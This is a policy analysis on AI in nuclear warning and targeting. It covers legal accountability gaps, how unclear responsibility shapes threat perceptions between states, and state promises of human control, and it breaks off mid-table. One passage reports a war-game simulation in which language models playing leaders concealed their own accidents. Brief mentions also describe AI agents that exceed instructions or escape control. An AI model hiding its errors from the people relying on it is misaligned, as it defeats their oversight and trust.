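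Armed forces can punish carelessness under their own rules, but then the military that made the mistake also decides whether anyone should answer for it. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, argue that some errors militaries call mistakes are criminal, and that states have a legal duty to prevent certain mistakes. An earlier draft, *Mistakes in War* (2024), describes the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The US military disciplined sixteen members but called the attack a "tragic accident" and found no war crime. If the Minab investigation finds only careless use of old data, discipline of this kind may be the most that follows.

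### The superior who should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable steps. Malik and colleagues explain why this rule may not work against a commander who ignored bad test results, although it seems to fit that case. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, an appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. It required information that had actually put the commander on notice of crimes, and knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough. The Rome Statute's wording is broader, so prosecutors could still argue negligence. But a system that acts at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs.

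A more basic difficulty is that Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit one, and the officer in the false-warning case did not intend one. If nobody under the commander committed a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Some moral theories hold commanders responsible for whatever they delegate, but the Statute does not. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is an even more lenient standard than the one for commanders.

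### Suing the company

The Supreme Court set out the American *government contractor defence* in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned. His family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

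- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions are hard to apply to a learned model. If the contract set only a maximum error rate, survivors could argue that the government never approved a precise design. The company could answer that officials had approved the training data, the tests and the alarm threshold. The last condition encourages the company to disclose the dangers it has found but gives it little reason to look for more.

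Families of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*. The government is immune from claims about combat activities in wartime, and the judges extended this protection to the manufacturers. They reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks, even when it attacks them by mistake. The ruling would be a serious obstacle for survivors of a mistaken launch.

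A claim that passed these tests could still fail for lack of evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families argued that it had contained no real secrets, but the courts refused to reopen the case. The government would have a much stronger claim to secrecy for a nuclear warning model than it had for the report.

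### Paying without proof of guilt

Convicting someone may be the wrong aim if nobody had a guilty mind. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. States would pay for serious violations of the law of armed conflict without anyone having to prove criminal intent.

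If states had to pay for mistaken attacks regardless of fault, victims would no longer have to find out who made the mistake in the model, and states would have a reason to test more carefully. Nuclear-armed states have accepted a similar rule for satellites. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board crashed in northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

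States have not adopted war torts, and the proposal fits conventional weapons better than nuclear ones. It was designed for weapons that choose their own targets, while in the false-warning case a human leader decided. A government could avoid a rule limited to autonomous weapons by having a person approve everything, so the rule would have to cover advisory software as well. Compensation would also be more than a country that had just fought a nuclear war could realistically pay. The Flight 655 settlement averaged about $249,000 per victim, and at that rate a million deaths would cost $249 billion.

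Payment can also end the search for an explanation, as it did when the United States and Iran settled. A war-torts rule would work better if the state had to publish its findings as well as pay, and it would also need a court with the power to order both.

### Which court?

The table shows which nuclear-armed states have joined the Rome Statute and which have accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A state that has not accepted that jurisdiction can still agree to a particular case or be bound by a treaty that sends disputes to the Court.

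| State | Party to the Rome Statute | Accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, but excludes most disputes about nuclear weapons |
| France | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No |
| Russia | No | No |
| China | No | No |
| India | No | Yes, but excludes armed conflict and self-defence |
| Pakistan | No | Yes, but excludes national security |
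| Israel | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No |

The International Criminal Court can also try citizens of other states for war crimes committed on a member's territory, so a missile that landed in Germany or Japan could give it jurisdiction. The accused would still have to be arrested. When France joined, it declared that the Rome Statute's rules on war crimes covered only conventional weapons. The Statute does not allow reservations, so the judges might reject that reading, but the declaration shows how a nuclear-armed member expects them to interpret the rules.

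Claims between states face similar barriers. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, and the court dismissed them in 2016 without ruling on the substance. The following year Britain added an exclusion for nuclear weapons to its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Survivors of a mistaken attack could not easily sue the attacking state in their own courts either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

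Aviation law is more developed. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026) cites a Security Council resolution that treats using weapons against civil aircraft in flight as contrary to customary law. Treaties also allow states to bring some of these disputes to court. In July 2023, Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice over Flight 752. According to Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK*, Iran disputes the Court's jurisdiction, and the group representing the victims' countries called an Iranian trial of ten military personnel a "sham".

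The families of Flight 752 are still waiting for a ruling, even though a treaty specifies a court for such disputes. The nuclear-armed states have no comparable treaty for a mistaken launch. A country hit by such a launch could have a strong claim against the state responsible but no court with the power to hear it.

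## How can unclear responsibility raise threat perceptions between states?

A government that thinks a rival has just attacked it cannot wait years for a court to rule. It has to guess what the rival intended, and the guess depends partly on who seems to have made the decision. *Threat perception* is one state's estimate of another's capability and intention to harm it. AI in nuclear warning and targeting could raise that estimate in four ways:

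- A rival may be unable to tell an accident from an order.
- An attacker may blame a machine for something it did on purpose.
- Outsiders cannot check a government's promise that humans remain in control.
- AI that finds and tracks missiles may look like preparation for a first strike.

Mistaking an accident for an order and making false excuses both depend on unclear responsibility. Promises that can't be checked depend on it only partly, because the underlying problem is that outsiders cannot inspect the software. The fear of missile tracking comes from the capability alone, and would remain even if everyone knew who was responsible for the programme.

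A rival's uncertainty depends on what it can find out. If a president secretly orders an attack, the president is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. But a rival that cannot trace the order is as uncertain as it would be after a real accident.

There is little direct evidence that accountability gaps change how nuclear-armed states see one another. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to assess empirically even the broader question of how AI affects stability between nuclear powers. The case for the four mechanisms therefore relies on argument, a well-documented bombing from 1999 and surveys on related questions.

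### Accident or order?

It is usually clear which country launched a ballistic missile, but responsibility for an intrusion into a warning network can be very hard to establish. Malik and colleagues distinguish between which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Investigators might trace an intrusion to a rival's military server without learning whether a general ordered it, an AI agent exceeded its instructions, or a third country had taken over the server. According to the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough evidence to attribute it to that government.

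AI could make cyberattacks harder or easier to trace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers who use similar AI are harder to tell apart, and that attacks with less human involvement may leave fewer clues about who was behind them. AI may also make it easier to frame another country. But it could help investigators combine evidence from many sources, and an attacker's own version of an AI system might behave in recognisable ways.

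In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese specialists warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, notes that such a system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control.

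*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives a rough idea of how leaders may interpret accidents in a nuclear crisis. In its simulation, language models played the leaders of two states, and accidental escalation occurred in 18 of 21 games. After its opponent had an accident, one model identified the opponent's signals as unreliable, but attributed this to the opponent's character and did not consider a mechanical failure. The models also did not disclose their own accidents, although the game prompted them to consider it. Real leaders may behave differently, since they have advisers and telephones, and their own lives are at stake.

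### What records can change

Suppose that software belonging to State A shuts down one of State B's warning radars for ten minutes during a crisis, and State A says it was an accident. State B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the shutdown was deliberate. A state can produce convincing records 80% of the time after an accident, while an attacker can fake such records 10% of the time. These numbers are invented.

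Out of 100 such incidents, 20 would be attacks and 80 would be accidents. State A would produce convincing records after 64 of the accidents (80%) and 2 of the attacks (10%). If it produces them, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to 2 in 66, about 3%. The remaining 16 accidents and 18 attacks come without convincing records, so if State A produces none, the chance rises to 18 in 34, about 53%. If neither side keeps records, State B learns nothing from their absence, and its estimate stays at 20%.

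Keeping records reduces suspicion of an honest state four times out of five, but in the fifth case the state looks guiltier than it would if nobody had expected records.

A state may also have good records and refuse to release them because they would reveal how its systems work. If honest states withhold half of their convincing records for this reason, missing records are weaker evidence of an attack. The chance of an attack is then about 27% without records and 6% with them.

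The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with honest accidents still yielding convincing records 80% of the time.

| State B's initial suspicion | How often attackers can fake records | Suspicion after convincing records | Suspicion without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 11% | 43% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 33% | 95% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 92% |

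If attackers can produce convincing records as often as honest states can, the records give State B no evidence either way. If State B was already 80% sure of an attack, even records that are hard to fake leave it believing there is a one-in-three chance of one. The records must also arrive before State B responds, which could mean within minutes if the incident involves a warning radar.

### "The machine did it"

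*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that opaque AI systems give governments a chance to deflect responsibility. State A could shut down the radar deliberately, blame a software error and hope that State B held back. The excuse would be weak in court, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces' software does. But it could still prevent retaliation if it made the incident look less intentional for long enough.

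This dishonesty would increase suspicion of honest states. In the example, if attackers could fake records 40% of the time instead of 10%, suspicion of an honest state with good records would rise from 3% to 11%. State B also has more reason to believe the excuse as real accidents become more common.

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two experiments on how AI affects decisions in a crisis between states. American national security experts surveyed for the paper thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than an accident involving only human operators. This suggests that a government that blamed its software might face a harsher response than one that blamed a soldier.

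This result has several possible explanations. The experts may have thought that a state which uses an AI-enabled weapon has chosen to run a risk. They may have doubted that the incident was really an accident, or wanted to punish someone and found no human operator to blame. Unclear responsibility matters most to the last two explanations, but comparing AI accidents with human ones cannot separate them from the first. The experiment also concerned a weapon that had killed soldiers, so the experts might judge a faulty nuclear warning differently.

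### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999 the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing people inside. That year it explained the mistake to China, another nuclear-armed state, in some detail and agreed to pay compensation, and in April 2000 it punished several of the people involved. China still did not believe the explanation. The mistake did not involve AI, but it began with a wrong location and an outdated database, much as the attack on the school in Minab did.

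On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the error to a congressional committee in July (CIA 1999).

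The CIA had the agency's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the building, and estimated its position using a land navigation method that gives only approximate locations. The estimate gave the embassy's location instead. Officials reviewed the proposed target at three CIA meetings without discussing how the officer had located it.

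Military staff then searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other sensitive sites nearby, but the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the targeting databases.

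One officer nearly caught the mistake. He came across the proposed target by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away. Three days before the bombing, he called the task force in Naples to raise his doubts. That evening he found information that supported them, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned the building was on that night's target list. He called Naples again and was told the aircraft was already on its way.

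According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, China demanded a public apology, a thorough investigation, immediate publication of a detailed report, and severe punishment for those responsible. It also suspended high-level military exchanges and postponed talks on arms control, so China and the United States lost some of the meetings where they might have discussed their suspicions. In USIA's *DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations* (1999), an American official said Beijing had broken off cooperation "in pretty much every area".

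President Clinton apologised several times, and in June he sent Thomas Pickering, a senior diplomat, to Beijing to present the findings. Pickering told the Chinese government that nobody had realised at any stage that the bombs were aimed at the embassy (U.S. State Department, *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999). The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, which it described as a "voluntary humanitarian payment" (Dumbaugh, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, 2000), and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage rioters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

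The CIA took eleven months to discipline employees over the bombing. An agency board could not yet judge certain individuals, so it first sent the inspector general a list of questions left unanswered in the inspector general's report. The board's memo, CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (2009), became public ten years after the bombing. In April 2000 the CIA fired one employee and gave six others penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000). Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts, The Independent reported.

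Chinese officials were not persuaded, and state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal after Pickering's visit. In April 2000 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) also rejected the outcome of the American review. The ministry argued that the embassy was clearly marked, appeared on American maps and looked nothing like the procurement agency. Tenet had said that the American government's 1997 map did not show the embassy's new location, though some other maps did. Robert Manning, an Asia specialist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2000), doubted that Beijing would believe the Americans whatever they did.

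The ministry found it hard to believe the American explanation that several people had neglected their duties and every level of review had missed the mistake. Yet this is how the problem of many hands usually looks to people inside the organization. A rival may find a true account of many small failures less convincing than a false account of one large failure. If an accident with a learned model involved a developer, a data supplier, a tester and several officers, an honest explanation could sound even more like an excuse.

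China's disbelief also depended on its high opinion of American competence. A government that thinks its rival can hit any building it chooses will suspect that a mistaken strike was deliberate. Horowitz expects people to overrate many new uses of AI at first and perhaps underrate them later. A state that overrates a rival's AI targeting system may refuse to believe that a real accident was accidental. If it underrates the system, it may accept a false claim that a deliberate strike was an accident.

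The bombing is weaker evidence that unclear responsibility caused the suspicion. China opposed the war, and the deaths alone would have caused anger. Its government may also have had political reasons to reject the explanation publicly, whatever its officials believed. Some newspapers claimed that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose, but a New York Times investigation in April 2000 found no evidence of this, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. By June both governments said relations had improved.

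The case does show that an explanation, discipline and compensation may not be enough. The explanation came almost six weeks after the bombing, from the government that had dropped the bombs, and China could not question the officers or inspect the databases for itself. If China was initially 80% sure that the attack was deliberate, and thought the Americans could fake convincing evidence 40% of the time, then by the calculation in the example above it would still be 67% sure after hearing the explanation. These percentages are only illustrative, but a government could reason carefully about an honest explanation and still reject it.

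### Promises that a rival cannot check

Governments can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot see who or what approves a warning in a rival's command post. An outside observer could not tell whether software advises an officer or acts on its own, because the difference may be a single setting. A state could also change that setting in a crisis, after inspectors had left.

Even an honest promise of human control may mean different things to different governments. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to agree on a definition of meaningful human control. He worries that they could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. One government might mean that an officer examines the sensor data, and another that an officer can interrupt a launch sequence already under way. Each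 could then suspect the other of breaking its promise even though both had kept their promises as they understood them.

Secrecy can make such suspicions last for decades. Horowitz notes that outsiders still disagree about how the Soviet Perimeter system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Unclear responsibility is only part of this problem. If a government named the officers who must approve a warning and described what they can see and reject, a rival would know what the government was promising. But the rival would still have to take the government's word that the software could not bypass those officers, so its doubt could remain even if everyone inside the system knew who was responsible.

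### When tracking missiles looks like preparing to strike

Shanahan thinks AI that tracks mobile missiles and submarines would be destabilising, because states count on those forces to survive a first strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar argument, and Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, cites the possibility that AI combined with mobile autonomous sensors could threaten missile launchers on the move.

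A small improvement in tracking can greatly increase a rival's chance of destroying all of a state's mobile launchers. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and a rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. About ten would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be less than 1 in 30,000. If the rival's chance of destroying each launcher rose to 99%, one would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be about 37% (0.99^100). These figures are invented, and the launchers' chances of survival would not really be independent, since one flaw in the tracking software could save many of them.

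The state with the launchers does not know whether its rival's success rate is 90% or 99%. Cautious planners will prepare for the higher figure. They may disperse the launchers early in a crisis, build more of them or plan to fire before an attack arrives. The rival may then see any of these steps as preparation for war.

Better accountability would not make the launchers safer, because the rival could still find them even if it kept perfect records and named the officer who must approve every attack. A believable assurance about the capability itself might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states would want assurances that a rival's work on AI will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. Intentions are still hard to judge, because the same analysis of satellite images could help verify an arms control treaty or choose targets.

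Fear of a first strike can also lead states to adopt systems that make responsibility less clear. Johnson argues that states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive such a strike, such as North Korea or perhaps China, may be more inclined to automate them. Horowitz likewise expects that states more confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If one state gets better at tracking another's nuclear forces, it could therefore push the other towards automated systems whose actions are harder to interpret.

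Software can also distort a state's estimate of the threat. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive, and that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. The program's output may have looked like independent evidence of American intentions, although it partly reflected what Soviet officials already believed.

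### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy their own country. Fear of that outcome would not stop a computer from launching. Automating the launch is therefore like throwing the steering wheel out of a car heading straight for another, because the other driver then knows that only he can swerve.

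The study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Participants read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin first warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants answered questions and then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

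*Credibility* here means how likely participants thought Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. *Effectiveness* means how much the threat made them oppose crossing it. The table shows the MPs' average answers.

| Question to MPs | Vague threat | Explicit threat, humans in control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
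| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to the threat's credibility among the MPs, with an estimated difference of about half a percentage point that was not statistically significant. But automation did make the threat more effective. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the launch was automated than when humans controlled it, equivalent to roughly ten of the 117 MPs.

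The public reacted more strongly. In the 2023 sample, automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accident by about 13. When the launch was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept the decision. The text they read about automation stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second sample read a milder version without that sentence. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its extra effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

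*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The effect on credibility was statistically significant among the public but not among the MPs, who are closer to the people who would make the decision.

The public saw Russia as more threatening after an automated nuclear threat than after a vague one. But the automated threat did not raise threat perception significantly more than an explicit threat under human control did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the explicit threat had already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. The content of Putin's threat seems to have affected threat perception more than whether a person or a computer would carry it out.

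The study did not measure accountability. Participants knew that Putin had issued the threat and switched on the system, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Even when a computer controlled the launch, there was little doubt about who was responsible. The results therefore concern delegation to a machine and cannot show what happens when a rival does not know whether anyone gave an order.

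To test whether unclear responsibility raises threat perceptions, researchers would have to describe the same AI accident to every participant and vary how well the rival state accounts for it. Some participants would learn that the rival had named a responsible officer and released its records, and others only that it had blamed the software. The researchers could then compare how the two groups judged the rival's intentions and whether they wanted to retaliate.

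Some existing war games come close to this design. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that varied what experienced national security specialists knew about a rival's use of AI. In the game reported in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an American AI-enabled weapon misfires and causes casualties among China's maritime militia. But the players advised the American side, so the game cannot show how Chinese leaders would have interpreted the misfire.

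### When doubt helps leaders step back

Leaving responsibility unclear may also help a leader who wants to avoid war. If nobody can prove an incident was deliberate, the leader can call it an accident, accept an apology and resist demands for revenge. A public finding that a particular general gave the order would make restraint harder to defend at home.

In March 2022, an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, which is also nuclear-armed, without killing anyone. India took two days to admit publicly that it had fired the missile by accident. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate, even before India had held anyone responsible. India later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan rejected the Indian inquiry as inadequate but still did not retaliate. However, the missile carried no warhead and arrived in peacetime, which made an accident easier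 to believe than it would be in a war.

Schwartz and Horowitz similarly suggest that the MPs may have found backing down easier to justify to the public when they could point to an unprecedented automated system. Uncertainty about what the machine would do may also have made them more careful. The experiment tested neither explanation, so both are speculative.

Other studies also suggest that AI can make people more cautious. The experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. According to VCU, an American university, its researcher Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. When AI was in charge, the participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would in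 a traditional crisis. These results concern AI on people's own side, but Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were harsher when a rival's AI had killed Americans.

Whether ambiguity prevents a war depends partly on how much suspicion a leader will tolerate. In the radar example, suppose State B's leader retaliates only if an attack seems more than 50% likely. If neither side keeps records, the leader's suspicion stays at 20% and the leader never retaliates. If both sides keep records, the leader retaliates whenever convincing ones are missing, including after 16 honest accidents in every 100 incidents. For this patient leader, record-keeping makes mistaken retaliation more common.

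A more suspicious leader might retaliate whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. Without records, this leader would retaliate after all 100 incidents, including the 80 that were accidents. With records, mistaken retaliations would fall to 16. Records therefore help protect peace when the leader is suspicious, even though they endanger it when the leader is patient.

The patient leader's restraint also has a drawback, because all 20 deliberate attacks go unpunished when nobody keeps records. An attacker who notices this has a reason to try again and blame the software again. After several unexplained radar failures, State B would find it harder to call the next one an accident, and a patient leader might lose patience.

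Governments can keep some of the benefits of ambiguity without leaving a rival to guess. State A could show its records privately to State B and say little in public, so that State B's leader could accept the explanation without a public argument over every detail. This would work only if State A had kept the records and State B trusted them. State A has to decide whether to keep records before an accident happens, when it doesn't yet know how patient State B's leader will be.

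## What have states promised, and what would make someone answerable?

Most public commitments on nuclear AI concern the final decision to launch. Only a few extend to the warnings and target lists that shape it, and none identifies an official who must answer if the software fails.

### What the promises cover

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning ...". The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review contains a very similar promise. The word "informing" is important because missile warnings and advice about targets both inform the decision to launch. But the three governments did not define "critical", so it is unclear whether the promise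 covers software that filters satellite data before any officer sees it.

"Involvement" is also a low standard, because an officer who forwards an alarm without being able to check it still counts as involved. In its own policy on military AI, also from 2022, Britain promises only "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

The United States included the broad wording in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other states joined that November. The wording returned in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document that about 60 states, but not China, endorsed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed a narrower version, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could let an AI system classify a launch,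 estimate the damage and rank the responses without breaking that promise.

The US Congress was more specific in its defence authorisation act for 2025. The act declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the President's decision. Those are the last steps before a launch, and the provision does not mention early warning. It also sets no penalty and gives no official the job of certifying compliance. Congress would have to pass another act to impose a stronger duty, and it was still negotiating the defence authorisation act for 2027 in late November 2026.

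In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, so it covers warning systems too. The resolution isn't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

The NPT's members held their next review conference in New York in the spring of 2026 but did not settle the matter. Four months later, Daryl Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, wrote in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there were still "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms".

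Russia has not publicly joined the promises on human control. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President and lists reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for their use. The published doctrine does not specify who must vouch that the data is reliable.

Since 2003, India's policy has been that only civilian political leaders can authorise nuclear retaliation. India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which makes it less dependent on a quick warning. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul document, which India did not, so on paper Pakistan accepts a broader principle than the one Biden and Xi agreed on, but it has not published how it would apply that principle.

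| Commitment or policy | Launch decision | Detection and warning | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered on the same condition |
| British policy on military AI, 2022 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covers carrying out the President's decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
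| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered as part of nuclear command systems | Unclear |
| Russian doctrine, 2024 | Reserved to the President | Data must be reliable; no rule on AI | No public rule on AI |
| Indian doctrine, 2003 | Reserved to civilian leaders | No public rule on AI | No public rule on AI |
| Pakistan, through the Seoul document | Covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered on the same condition |

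The narrow promises don't cover the work armed forces most want AI to do. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. He did not specify whether those streams include missile warnings. The command could use AI this way without breaking the promise Biden made to Xi.

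### The agreement of September 2026

At the White House in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Trade officials had laid the groundwork. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue that month, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

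The two governments announced the result in different terms. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, but the term usually means a machine far more capable than people, which does not describe a program that sorts radar tracks. An American official who read the term in its usual sense could conclude that the channel did not cover a faulty warning model.

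The Chinese account also included a statement that AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the two accounts and notes that the agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it. It calls the dialogue a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid accidents without limiting what either may build.

The topics announced for the talks related only loosely to nuclear warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he added the testing of advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment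 firmly in command".

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the November talks to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to. A penalty for failing to report would be the first part of the arrangement to hold a country accountable in any real way.

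Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover the approval of a single target, but the other two might not.

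No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An American official could hardly hold China to wording that only Bessent has used.

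It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, but this was only an announcement that the meeting would happen.

### Seven proposals

Several proposals go further than these promises, and the table lists the main problem each would address. The active responsibility gap is the one that people can close before harm occurs.

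| Proposal | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost | What a rival could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named official approves each system | Accountability gap | Slower updates | That the post exists |
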